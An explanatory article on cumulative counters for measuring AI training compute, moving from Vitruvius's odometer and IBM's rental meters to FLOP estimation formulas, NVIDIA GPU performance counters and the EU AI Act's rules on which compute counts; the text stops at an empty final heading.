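# Odometer-style counters for tracking the compute and data used in AI training

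## How an odometer works, and the usage meters once fitted to computers

An odometer measures how far a vehicle has travelled by counting the turns of one of its wheels. AI governance researchers have proposed a similar device for computers. It would sit on or beside the processors that train an AI model and add up the work they do, and a regulator or auditor could later read the total. Such a device is a cumulative counter, which adds each event to a running total that is not meant to go down.

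Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using large amounts of data. A training run is this process from start to finish. For the largest models, it often lasts months and occupies thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for the matrix arithmetic that AI models need, such as GPUs and Google's TPUs. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers held in the computer's equivalent of scientific notation. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations per second, so FLOP and FLOP/s are related as miles are to miles per hour. Developers usually count training data in tokens, small units that in text are words or pieces of words.

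Governments are interested in the total because it roughly indicates how capable a model is likely to be before anyone has tested it. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, developers of general-purpose models face extra duties once the computation used in training passes 10^25 FLOP. Which computation counts toward that figure is a separate legal question. One chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s would need almost 800 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 10,000 such chips would need 29 days. At present, regulators have to rely on the total that the developer calculates from its own records, since nobody outside has an instrument to read.

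### Vitruvius's carriage

The Roman architect Vitruvius described an odometer in *On Architecture* in the first century BC and credited it to his predecessors. The carriage has wheels four feet across, so each turn carries it twelve and a half feet along the road. A drum fixed to the hub has a single tooth, which at each turn of the wheel pushes a second drum, mounted upright above it, forward by one of its 400 teeth. The second drum therefore goes round once every 400 turns of the wheel, or 5,000 feet, which is a Roman mile. A tooth on the side of the second drum then moves a third drum, which lies flat and holds a small round stone in each of its holes. Each step brings one hole over a pipe, and its stone drops, ringing, into a bronze vessel. Counting the stones at the end of the day gives the number of miles travelled.

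Historians disagree about whether any Roman built an odometer. Leonardo da Vinci tried to follow the Roman description of one and failed. The engineer André Sleeswyk built a working replica in 1981, after replacing Leonardo's square gear teeth with pointed ones.

The calculation behind all this is one line:

distance = turns of the wheel × circumference of the wheel

The circumference is π times the diameter, so a four-foot wheel covers 12.57 feet in a turn, not 12.5. By the time a stone falls to mark a mile, the carriage has gone about 5,027 feet, 27 more than the 5,000 counted, so the count is low by half a per cent. A parallel edition of Vitruvius's *The Ten Books on Architecture* sets Gwilt's English translation beside Morgan's, and both give four feet for the diameter and 12.5 for the turn, so the rounding probably goes back to the Latin.

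Simple as it is, the machine has five parts that can go wrong separately, and a counter for AI chips would need all of them:

- an event, here one turn of the wheel
- a conversion factor, which turns events into the quantity people care about (12.5 feet per turn)
- a register, which holds the total (the stones in the vessel)
- a seal, which keeps people from altering the total. Vitruvius puts the upper drums in cases fastened firmly to the carriage, but he mentions no lock on the vessel, and a passenger could presumably take out a stone or add one
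- a reading, which is a person counting the stones and noting the number

The register also has a limited size. Vitruvius calls for about as many holes in the third drum as the number of miles a carriage can cover in a day. Once the last stone has dropped, further miles go uncounted until somebody refills the drum.

### How the errors grow

Suppose wear has made the wheel's circumference 2% smaller than the figure used in the calculation. Each turn now covers 12.25 feet, so a stone drops every 4,900 feet. After a true journey of 100 miles, 102 stones have dropped into the vessel, and after 1,000 miles (with refills), 1,020 have. In general, if the true circumference is (1 − e) times the assumed one, the reading is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − e), which for e = 0.02 means 2.04%. The percentage error stays constant, so the surplus miles increase with distance and further driving does not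 average them out.

Other errors become smaller relative to the distance as the journey gets longer. The stones count only whole miles, so the carriage may have gone up to a mile farther than the count indicates, however long the journey. Random variation between turns, from ruts and bumps, partly cancels. If each turn is typically off by 5%, independently of the rest, the typical error after N turns is 5% of a turn times the square root of N. The error is about 12 feet after one mile and 125 feet after 100 miles, or about 0.25% and 0.025% of the distance. Over a long count, a small constant error in the conversion factor therefore matters far more than fairly large random variation.

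The wheel's turns can also fail to match the distance travelled. An odometer counts too much when the wheel spins in mud and too little when it locks and drags. Even a perfect mechanism measures only how far the wheel has rolled, so a driver who circles a field all afternoon will collect as many stones as one who covers the same distance and reaches the next town.

Instead of counting distance, a traveller can find their position from an outside reference, such as a milestone or a satellite signal. A counter works even where no such reference is available, but its errors accumulate, whereas an error in one outside fix does not affect the next. Robot engineers constantly face this problem. *Robust tightly coupled pose estimation* (2020), a paper on combining a camera with motion sensors and wheel-speed readings, describes the wheel odometer as a source of a continuous track with "an unavoidable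 cumulative error".

*Wheel Odometry-Based Localization for Autonomous Wheelchair* (2024) reports a test in which an electric wheelchair was driven around a square six metres on a side. At the far corner, after 12 metres of driving, the wheel counts gave its position as (5.55, 5.5) instead of (6, 6), an error of 67 centimetres. The counts still disagreed with the true position when the wheelchair got back to its starting point. A carriage odometer would probably do better, since the wheelchair's software also has to work out direction from the wheels, and a small error in direction affects every later position. But both need an independent check. The experimenters found the error because they knew the dimensions of the square, and they could not have found it from the wheel counts alone. For cars, the independent check is mostly service records, which also help buyers catch sellers who have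 wound an odometer back.

### The meters on IBM's rented computers

IBM computers once had usage meters that worked like odometers, because IBM rented the machines out by the month and charged for extra use. Strickland's *IBM Rental Practice* describes the charges for the 1401, a business computer that rented for at least $2,500 a month and often $6,000 to $10,000. The rent covered one shift, or 176 hours of use a month. Each month the customer recorded the meter's beginning and ending readings and paid extra if the difference was more than 176 hours. Strickland and his colleagues think the rate for extra hours was 40% of the base rate, but he warns that their memory is fallible. If that rate is right, a customer on the lowest rent who ran 100 hours over would have paid about $570 more.

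IBM introduced the policy when some 1401s were already in customers' offices, so its customer engineers, who maintained the machines, installed meters there. The System/360, a family of computers IBM announced in 1964, also had meters. *Iconic consoles of the IBM System/360 mainframes, 55 years old* (Shirriff, 2019) describes "odometer-style usage meters" below the emergency power-off knob. It gives the basic allowance as a 40-hour week, which is close to 176 hours a month.

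IBM had to decide what counted as use, and it built its decisions into the hardware. On the 1401, according to Strickland, the meter ran only while the processor was executing instructions. Time spent waiting for an operator to respond to a halt, or for the last card to be read, cost nothing, and some customers paid less than before. On the System/360, the meter also ran during input and output. A wire in the cable between the processor and its peripherals let a device such as a tape drive keep the processor's meter running from the moment the device accepted a command until it finished. On a small IBM machine of about 1971, when someone stepped through a program by hand, each press of the start key added 400 microseconds to the meter. It is hard to call any of these definitions of use the correct one, and a different definition would have produced a different bill for the same month's work.

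Customers did not pay for the time an engineer spent running the machine to repair it, so IBM added a second meter and a key. When the engineer turned the key, the hours went onto the service meter instead of the customer's. On the System/360 Model 65, turning the key also lit a console lamp marked TEST, which made the change hard to hide from anyone in the room. The mechanism could not detect whether an hour was really maintenance, because it registered only the position of the switch, so it relied on the person with the key to use it honestly.

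IBM let customers take the readings that determined their own bills, probably because it owned the machines and its engineers could check the dial when they came in regularly to service them. The meter kept a cumulative total, so a customer who took 50 hours off the January reading would find those hours in February's total. To keep them hidden, the customer would have to lower every later reading for as long as the rental lasted, and an engineer who checked the dial at any point in that time would find the discrepancy.

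Moving hours between months would have been harder to catch. Suppose the meter goes from 1,000 to 1,200 in one month and to 1,350 in the next, and the customer owes for 24 extra hours in the first month. If the customer writes down 1,176 at the end of that month, the two months come out at 176 and 174 hours, with nothing extra to pay, and the final reading is still correct. The register protects the total, but people can still misstate how it was divided. An AI developer with one accurate total to divide among several training runs could do the same.

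A regulator would also lack most of IBM's advantages. AI developers own their chips or rent them from cloud companies, and the people who service the machines do not work for the government. A law or treaty would have to create the access that IBM had automatically because it rented out its own machines.

Readings were also sometimes wrong by accident. In a *Report to Congress of United States*, the Comptroller General of the United States traced the Federal Housing Administration's overpayments of rent to inaccurate records of how long it used its data-processing machines. Because such errors can cost the customer money, a machine's user can also have reason to want a good meter.

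The extra-shift charge applied only to machines that IBM still owned, though customers who bought theirs did pay for any maintenance they wanted outside the main shift. In the late 1960s leasing companies began buying IBM computers and renting them out for less than IBM did. IBM responded in 1971 with a plan that dropped the extra-shift charge for customers who committed to a fixed term. By February 1974 Datapro's *IBM System/370* (1974), a buyer's guide to the next family of machines, listed 12-month and 24-month leases with unlimited use at no extra charge. Price competition, rather than any failure of the meters, seems to have ended the charge. Strickland remembers some grumbling about the policy but says his customers more or less accepted it.

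A meter on the console gives one total for everybody who uses the machine. That became awkward once many people shared a computer at the same time, and the designers of Multics, a time-sharing operating system of the 1960s, put the metering into software. The *Multics System-Programmers' Manual* (1966) describes a short routine that the system called whenever the processor switched from one program to another or handled an interrupt. The routine added the number of processor cycles just used to the right account. This gives a separate total for each user, in a much finer unit than the hour. However, the count is less secure than one on a sealed meter, because it is stored in the computer's own memory and anyone with control of the operating system can change it.

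Metering has survived where the maker keeps some control over the machine after delivery. Unisys's *Metering Technology* describes computers that arrive with up to ten times the processing power of the basic licence already switched on. Built-in software measures how much the customer uses and emails the figures to Unisys every month, and Unisys bills for anything above the base. IBM has also returned to charging by a running total. *And now for something completely different* (Baker, 2019) recounts that from 2002 the company charged many mainframe customers according to a rolling four-hour average of their consumption, so a busy afternoon could set the price. In May 2019 IBM announced a scheme that charges for total consumption over the year, much as an odometer records total distance.

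The old console meters counted hours, though, and the amount of computing done in an hour varied greatly between machines. Shirriff puts the System/360 Model 20 at about 5,700 additions a second, while IBM rated the Model 75 at about a million instructions a second. A full month's allowance of 176 hours therefore came to some 3.6 billion additions on the Model 20 and 630 billion instructions on the Model 75. This did not matter for rent, because each model had its own price. But anyone comparing a meter reading with a threshold in FLOP would have to know what the machine was doing in each of those hours.

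## What an AI chip can count, and how accurately counts convert to operations

Hours are as poor a measure of arithmetic on AI chips as they were on IBM's mainframes. Even the same chip can do several times more arithmetic in an hour running one program than running another. A counter could instead track any of three quantities: the clock cycles in which the chip's arithmetic units are working, the operations themselves, or the energy the chip uses, in joules. Counting operations would require no conversion, but NVIDIA's routine monitoring software gives customers percentages and rates, not a running total of operations. Anyone who wants a figure in FLOP today has to convert it from another measurement or calculate it from the model's design.

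### Chip-hours and the peak rate

The conversion from hours is

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips actually achieved. The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act, offers this as one of two standard methods. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

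One of the annex's examples is a language model whose developer reported using 370,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's H100. The H100's peak rate is 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP (the annex gives 6.5 × 10^23).

The hours and the peak rate are fairly reliable, but the 50% utilisation is a guess. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, puts typical utilisation in language model training between 20% and 60%. Across that range, the same 370,000 hours could correspond to anywhere from 2.6 × 10^23 to 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission lets developers use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%, and a guessed utilisation could easily put the estimate outside that margin.

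Utilisation at the low end of the range is not unusual either. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026) reports that training on a group of NVIDIA's own clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35% to 50% it describes as healthy. An hour meter does give an upper limit on operations, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. At 16 bits, 370,000 H100-hours cannot have produced more than about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

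### Six operations per parameter per token

The other standard method ignores the chips and starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting matrix multiplications. Most of a language model's parameters are weights, which are entries in large matrices. To process a token, the model multiplies a list of numbers representing the token by each matrix in turn. Every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass costs 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

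Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight so as to reduce the model's error. Take one matrix W with m rows and k columns, and let X hold the inputs for n tokens, one token per column. The forward pass computes Y = WX, which costs 2mkn FLOP. Let G be the gradient of the error with respect to Y, meaning how much the error would change with each entry of Y. The backward pass needs two products:

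- GXᵀ, the gradient for the weights, which costs 2mkn
- WᵀG, the gradient for the inputs, which the previous layer needs for its own backward pass, and which also costs 2mkn

The three products take 6mkn FLOP in total. Since W contains mk parameters and X contains n tokens, that is 6 FLOP per parameter per token. If a developer freezes some weights, so that training does not change them, the first of the two backward products is unnecessary and the factor for those weights falls to 4, as Erben and colleagues note. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, a factor of 6 gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

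The formula leaves out arithmetic that involves no weights. The largest omission is in attention, the part of the model that compares each token with others in the same text, because its cost per token grows with the length of the text. For example, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 that Erben and colleagues calculated by taking text length into account. Most of the training texts were about 8,000 tokens long, and only about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. The gap would be bigger for a model trained mainly on very long texts, and Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula for such models.

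The European Commission seems to have misstated this limit in a footnote, which accepts the short formula when the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. For an input of 131,000 tokens, one twelfth is about 11,000. Any modern language model has far more parameters than that, so the condition excludes nothing. The footnote cites a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues, but the paper's condition concerns the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Widths are in the thousands or tens of thousands, so the paper's condition does exclude some cases.

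P counts only the parameters that a token passes through. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, so using the total parameter count can make the result several times too high.

Using the database of Epoch AI, a research group, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar results for models whose developers had disclosed enough to calculate both. In an earlier comparison they cite, researchers had to guess some of the inputs, but the two methods still usually agreed and never differed by more than a factor of two.

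This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two methods often share an input. The utilisation figure that developers usually publish is model FLOP utilisation, or MFU. To calculate it, their software works out the number of operations from the model's design, then divides by the time taken and the peak rate of the chips. Putting that figure into the first formula gives

N × L × H × (6PD ÷ (N × L × H)) = 6PD

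The hours and the peak rate cancel, so the two methods agree whatever the chips did. The Llama comparison is similarly limited because both of its figures are calculated from the model's design. It shows that the short formula closely approximates the long one, but it doesn't measure what Meta's 16,384 H100s did. Measuring that would require a utilisation figure taken from the chips.

### Counting active cycles

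Chip designers build performance counters into their processors to help with tuning and debugging. These circuits record events such as active cycles. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA combined two of the readings into a measure they call Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU).

An H100 has 132 processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors. Each of them contains Tensor Cores, which multiply small matrices, alongside general-purpose arithmetic units. In one clock cycle the Tensor Cores of one block can do 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers, while its general-purpose units can do 256 operations on 32-bit numbers. Training consists almost entirely of matrix multiplication, so it makes sense to watch the Tensor Cores. Tensor-pipe activity is the fraction of cycles in which they are executing instructions, and the formula is

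OFU = tensor-pipe activity × (clock ÷ maximum clock)

The second factor is there because the clock speed changes. The H100's peak rate assumes the maximum speed of the Tensor Cores, 1,830 million cycles a second (MHz):

132 × 4,096 × 1,830 × 10^6 ≈ 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s

When the chip gets hot or draws too much power, it slows its clock. An active cycle still does the same amount of work, but there are fewer cycles in a second. An example in NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the documentation for part of its monitoring software, probably shows this effect. A test program kept the Tensor Cores of an A100, the H100's predecessor, about 93% active and achieved about 253 × 10^12 FLOP/s, but 93% of the A100's peak of 312 × 10^12 would be 290 × 10^12. A clock running at 87% of its maximum would account for the difference.

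Suppose an H100 is 50% active for a day at an average of 1,650 MHz. Its OFU is 0.5 × 1,650 ÷ 1,830, or 45%. Multiplying by the peak rate gives 4.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or about 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP over the day. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 260,000 chip-days.

The maximum clock speed also appears in the peak rate, so it cancels out of this calculation, but only if both places use the same value. On the H100 they might not, because the published peak assumes a clock speed below the 1,980 MHz that the rest of each processing block can reach. Someone who divided by 1,980 MHz and then multiplied by the published peak would get a total 8% too low. As with the worn wheel, the error is in the conversion factor, so it stays at 8% however long the run lasts.

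OFU also leaves out operations performed by the general-purpose units. This hardly matters in normal training, because matrix multiplication accounts for 99.8% of the operations in a standard transformer layer, the building block of most language models. Even if a program kept the general-purpose units busy all the time, they could add operations at only about 7% of the Tensor Cores' peak rate.

### Tests on single multiplications

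Pedersen and colleagues began with single matrix multiplications, because the exact number of operations is known in advance. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2MNK operations. They tested three number formats on the H100 and four on the GB200, a newer NVIDIA product, running 500 multiplications of random size for each format on each chip, 3,500 in all. Each ran for five minutes while they sampled the counters 10,000 times a second. They compared OFU with the true utilisation, which they calculated from the known number of operations and the measured speed.

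OFU came out too high, typically by one or two percentage points. The average error ranged from 0.64 points, for 8-bit numbers on the GB200, to 3.46 points, for a format called TF32 on the H100. The main reason is padding, in which the software cuts matrices into fixed-size tiles, fills incomplete tiles with zeros, and has the chip multiply the zeros too. If the tiles were 128 entries on each side, a multiplication with all three dimensions equal to 1,000 would have each dimension rounded up to 1,024 and take 7% more operations than necessary. For matrices at least 4,096 on a side, the measured excess averaged 2% to 3% when the dimensions were multiples of 128 and about 5% when they were not. For very small matrices, it could exceed 50%.

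When the researchers corrected for padding, the average error on the H100 fell to 0.06 points for 16-bit numbers, and at least 95% of the tests in every combination were within two points. The correction required the size of each multiplication and a separate profiling run. An outside verifier would have neither, so would have to use the uncorrected reading. Leaving the padding in is also arguably reasonable, since the chip did perform those operations. Either way, an excess of a few per cent is small compared with the threefold range that comes from guessing utilisation.

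### Tests on 608 training jobs

Between 27 August and 10 September 2025, Pedersen and colleagues collected readings every 30 seconds from 608 real training jobs that one of NVIDIA's research groups ran on H100s. Each job used between 8 and 5,888 GPUs. Nobody knew the true number of operations for these jobs, so the researchers compared OFU with the MFU that Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training software, had calculated from each model's design.

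OFU averaged 25.0% and MFU averaged 25.1%, but on individual jobs the two differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of a typical reading. Their correlation across jobs was only 0.53, where 1 would mean that the points lie on a straight line and 0 that they show no linear relationship. The overall averages match partly because jobs with too high an MFU offset jobs with too low a one, which doesn't help a verifier who is checking a single run.

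Some of the gap came from errors in how Megatron-LM counted operations. It reported an MFU of 54.27% for one job, which trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters on 288 GPUs. That made the job look like one of the most efficient in the fleet, but the hardware counters gave 25.58%. The model compressed the list of numbers for each token from 2,048 entries to 512 before passing it to the experts, but the software counted operations as if the experts worked on all 2,048, which inflated the total about threefold. In another group of jobs, the software treated every layer of a mixed design as an ordinary transformer layer and reported 24.51%, while the counters gave 15.56%. After programmers fixed that formula, the software reported about 18% for later runs of a similar model, and the counters gave 18.6%.

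Leaving out the 82 jobs with these two mistakes raised the correlation to 0.78. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large disagreements consistently came from the software's formulas and not from OFU. This slightly overstates their evidence. After they corrected the formula for the 288-GPU job, its MFU was 18.45%. The counters' figure was 39% higher than that, and the paper doesn't explain the remaining gap. Part of the difference in other jobs comes from recomputation, which the counters include and the software's formula may omit. Even without the 82 jobs, about one job in six showed a gap of more than 10 points.

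For a total, the size of the gap relative to the reading matters more than correlation. Two odometers would correlate perfectly even if one always showed twice the distance of the other. The larger jobs had smaller relative gaps. For jobs on 768 GPUs or more, the average gap in each size group was between 0.3 and 4.1 percentage points, or 2% to 12% of the software's figure. For the 48 jobs on 16 GPUs, it was 12.2 points, about half the software's figure. A run that reaches 10^25 FLOP within a few months needs thousands of chips, so the larger jobs are the relevant ones, and their errors would fit within the Commission's 30% margin. But only nine jobs ran at the largest size, and their MFU varied so little (13.6%, give or take 0.1) that they were probably close to repeats of one job.

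### Speedometer readings

Tensor-pipe activity is an average over a short window. By default NVIDIA's monitoring software provides one reading a second and can go down to one every tenth of a second, while at the other end the hardware averages over 30 seconds at most. This makes it a speedometer. To get a distance from a speedometer, somebody has to write down the speed at regular intervals, multiply each reading by the time it covers, and add up the results. For a chip the sum is

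operations = sum over all windows of (activity × clock × operations per cycle × seconds)

where an H100 working on 16-bit numbers does 132 × 4,096, or about 541,000, operations per cycle. At one reading every 30 seconds, 10,000 chips produce 28.8 million readings a day, and some other computer has to collect and add them all.

If a GPU activity reading is missed, the operations in its window go uncounted, because the next reading covers only its own window. IBM's customers, by contrast, could skip a month's reading and the next one would still include the hours. GPU readings can go missing in ordinary use. Programmers using NVIDIA's more detailed profiling tools may need to pause the routine monitoring first, because both use the same counters, and during the pause the monitoring software returns blanks. If that happened for an hour a day and the collecting program treated blanks as zero,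 the total for a steadily busy chip would be 4% low. The software can also return zeros when the chip is busy. The hardware cannot collect some combinations of measurements at once, so the software switches between them, and NVIDIA warns that sampling too fast while it does so returns zeros. A program that only adds up the readings would count these zeros as idle time.

Each clock reading is a snapshot, not an average. On an H100 repeating one large multiplication, the clock varied between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz. The resulting errors tend to average out over many readings. When Pedersen and colleagues sampled a GB200 every 30 seconds over a 50-minute test, the 95% margin of error on an average OFU of about 55% was at most 0.22 percentage points, and over a month of training it would be smaller.

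Newer chips already contain something closer to an odometer. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes another NVIDIA monitoring interface, available from the H100's generation onward. The user takes one sample at the start of a period and another at the end, and the software calculates the average activity in between. The underlying counters run continuously, so they capture short bursts of work between the two samples. But the software returns figures such as the percentage of time the chip spent on tensor operations, not the raw counts. NVIDIA could presumably expose the counts with a modest software change, though a counter left unread for months would also need a register large enough not to overflow in that time.

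### The energy total and the hour meter

NVIDIA's GPUs keep a cumulative total of the energy they use. According to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, a reference for programmers, supported GPUs from the Volta generation of 2017 onward, including data-centre models, can return their consumption in millijoules "since the driver was last reloaded". The driver is the software that controls the GPU, and an administrator can reload it at any time. The total therefore works like a car's trip meter, which can be reset. A missed reading does no harm while the driver stays loaded, but a reload restarts the total, and the record of any energy used since the last reading is lost. A record of the whole run would need a reading just before each reload.

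Converting joules to operations is harder than converting cycles to operations. If the H100 in the worked example drew 700 watts, its rated maximum, all day, it would use about 60 megajoules and do roughly 640 billion operations per joule. Another program could draw nearly as much power but use more of it to move data and less for arithmetic. A chip also draws power when idle.

The energy reading may be unreliable at low power. In *Value from nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption seems to be off by a factor*, a user of NVIDIA's developer forum reported that an idle GPU's energy total rose by only 70 to 100 joules every five seconds, although its power reading of 32 watts implied 160. This is one person's report about an idle chip and may not apply to training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) considers power a usable but coarse proxy for computing activity, and notes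 that no published study measures how often power monitoring misidentifies other heavy computing as AI training.

The same NVIDIA reference describes an hour meter. A "black box" record on the GPU stores the total number of seconds the GPU has had a driver loaded. The record seems to be in permanent memory on the circuit board, and if so, it would survive a driver reload. It is probably the closest thing on a current GPU to the dial on IBM's console, but it measures use much more loosely. Unlike the 1401's meter, it keeps running while the machine is idle.

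### The same cycle at different precisions

The conversions from cycles so far assumed 16-bit numbers. Storing numbers in fewer bits makes them less precise but lets the chip process more of them at once. On NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the operations in each cycle. The table uses the H100 from the worked example, 50% active at 1,650 MHz, and changes only the number format. TF32 is NVIDIA's faster substitute for ordinary 32-bit numbers in matrix multiplication.

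| Number format | Peak rate (10^12 FLOP/s) | FLOP in one day | Chip-days to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 494.5 | 1.9 × 10^19 | 520,000 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 3.9 × 10^19 | 260,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,978 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 130,000 |

The activity, the clock speed and therefore the OFU are the same in all three rows, so someone with only those readings could not tell which row applied. A wrong guess between 16 and 8 bits would change the total by a factor of two. The GB200 also supports 4-bit numbers, so its total could differ by a factor of four between 16 and 4 bits. This uncertainty is far larger than the errors from padding, clock samples or a few missing readings.

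Pedersen and colleagues describe OFU as "precision-agnostic", which is useful to an engineer who wants to know whether chips are idle, whatever number format they use. But a regulator who wants to total the operations has to account for the format. One of the paper's examples covers 711 hours of training on 6,144 GB200 GPUs, normally with a mixture of 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. During some periods of debugging, the team switched to 16-bit numbers alone. The rate of operations stayed about the same, but OFU rose because the chips needed more active cycles to do the same number of operations. A counter that converted active cycles to operations at a fixed rate would have wrongly recorded an increase in computing.

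In that run OFU agreed closely with the software's MFU. Averaged over each of 174 jobs, the correlation was 0.977, and the two were within one percentage point of each other on average. But to calculate MFU for a mixture of formats, the researchers needed an effective peak rate:

effective peak = total operations ÷ sum over formats of (operations in that format ÷ peak rate for that format)

If an H100 does half its operations at 16 bits and half at 8 bits, its combined peak is 1,319 × 10^12 FLOP/s. A simple average of the two peaks would give 1,484 × 10^12, which is too high because the chip spends two thirds of its working time on the slower half. The formula requires the number of operations in each format, which came from the training software. The close agreement therefore shows that the counters measure the share of capacity in use very accurately, but converting that share to a number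 of operations still requires information from the developer.

The conversion is fairly accurate when the format is known. Pedersen and colleagues measured how much faster a GB200 multiplied large matrices in each format than in TF32, and compared that speed-up with the one they inferred from OFU.

| Number format | Theoretical speed-up over TF32 | Measured | Inferred from OFU |
|---|---|---|---|
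| 16-bit | 2 | 1.78 | 1.85 |
| 8-bit | 4 | 3.27 | 3.51 |
| 4-bit | 8 | 6.10 | 6.75 |

The inferred figures are 4%, 7% and 11% too high. Some of the lost speed comes from extra work the smaller formats need, such as handling the scaling factors that keep very small and very large numbers within range.

Under the European Commission's guidance, all operations count equally whatever their precision. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training on the same chips, with the same activity, will therefore reach the threshold in half the time, so a counter cannot substitute active cycles for operations under the Act. Ignoring precision seems reasonable if the threshold is meant to track capability, because, as Erben and colleagues note, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with 16-bit numbers and the same number of operations.

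When chips handle work in several formats at once and the records do not distinguish them, Erben and colleagues suggest assuming the smallest format, so that any error overstates the total. A regulator worried about overlooking models might accept that. But a 16-bit run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP on a cluster that also did some 8-bit work would be counted as 1.2 × 10^25, above the European threshold, so developers would have good reason to want a more precise measurement.

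It is less clear what to count when models use very simple number formats. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with additions on one-bit weights. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 in the short formula could fall as low as 0.16 for such a model. They divide 6 by 38 because the simpler operations use roughly 38 times less energy. This adjusts for energy rather than the number of operations, since the model still has to do an addition for each weight. The adjustment is also hard to reconcile with a rule that all operations count equally.

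The obvious remedy is to count operations in each format separately. The hardware can already do this for short stretches. In their tests of padding, Pedersen and colleagues used a profiling tool that reads a separate operation counter for each precision. However, they ran it on one multiplication at a time, and such tools slow down the program they measure. The format a programmer chooses doesn't reliably show which circuits do the work, because NVIDIA's matrix software sometimes sends TF32 work through the circuits for 16-bit numbers. Ansari reports that H100s already have counters for FLOP, instructions and memory traffic, which were built for debugging and not to resist tampering, and that a governance system could adapt them. He still classes on-chip compute metering as "requires R&D", his category for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

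## Which operations belong to a training run

Even a counter that sorted operations perfectly by number format would add up everything its chip did, including tests, failed experiments and answers to customers' questions. Legal thresholds apply to one model at a time, so somebody has to decide which operations went into which model before comparing a reading with a threshold. Most of the information for that decision is in the developer's records, not in the chip.

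### What the European guidelines count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start from the broad rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large, general collection of data, and for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts it afterwards. It also includes compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training data that an AI model has produced.

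Generating synthetic data that is later discarded also counts. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the work of generating all 100 goes into the total, because the developer could not have picked the best 10 without making the others. The Commission also lists work that developers may leave out, and it expects to revise the list as training methods change.

| Work the chips do | Counts toward 10^25 FLOP? |
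|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model whose outputs this one learns from | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests that only diagnose | No |
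| Experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Recomputation to save memory | No |

A chip counter would record the work in every row. Some of the distinctions also depend on what the developer intended. Discarded samples count, but failed experiments in generating synthetic data do not. A developer who keeps one sample in 100 therefore counts all 100, but would count none after giving up and keeping nothing. Someone who makes ten batches and uses only the last could call the first nine discarded samples or failed experiments, even though the chips did the same work in both cases.

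A model's training compute carries over to a new model that reuses its weights, but not to one trained on its outputs. Suppose a model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If its developer averages its weights with those of another model, the combined model's count includes all 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts it above the threshold. If a developer instead trains a new model on its outputs, a method called distillation, the count includes only the compute used to generate those outputs and train the new model. That might total 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold, even though the new model could inherit much of the original's ability.

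The exclusion for public data exists because developers who collect text from the internet often cannot tell whether an AI model wrote it. Read literally, though, it would also let a developer leave the compute used to generate a synthetic dataset out of the total by publishing the dataset.

The count continues after release. In its FAQ, the European Commission treats every version that one developer derives from the same large pre-training run as the same model, even if the developer sells it under a new name. A model that starts at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and receives three updates of 10^24 each passes the threshold with the third, because the second brings it to exactly 10^25 and the presumption applies only above that. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the result only if the modification changes the model significantly. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification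 used more than a third of the original training compute.

A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps to identify general-purpose models of any kind. The guidelines define training compute more narrowly for models without systemic risk, counting only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. This apparently excludes compute used to generate synthetic data. The FAQ describes both thresholds in terms of cumulative compute, which makes the distinction less clear.

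### The rules at the end of 2026

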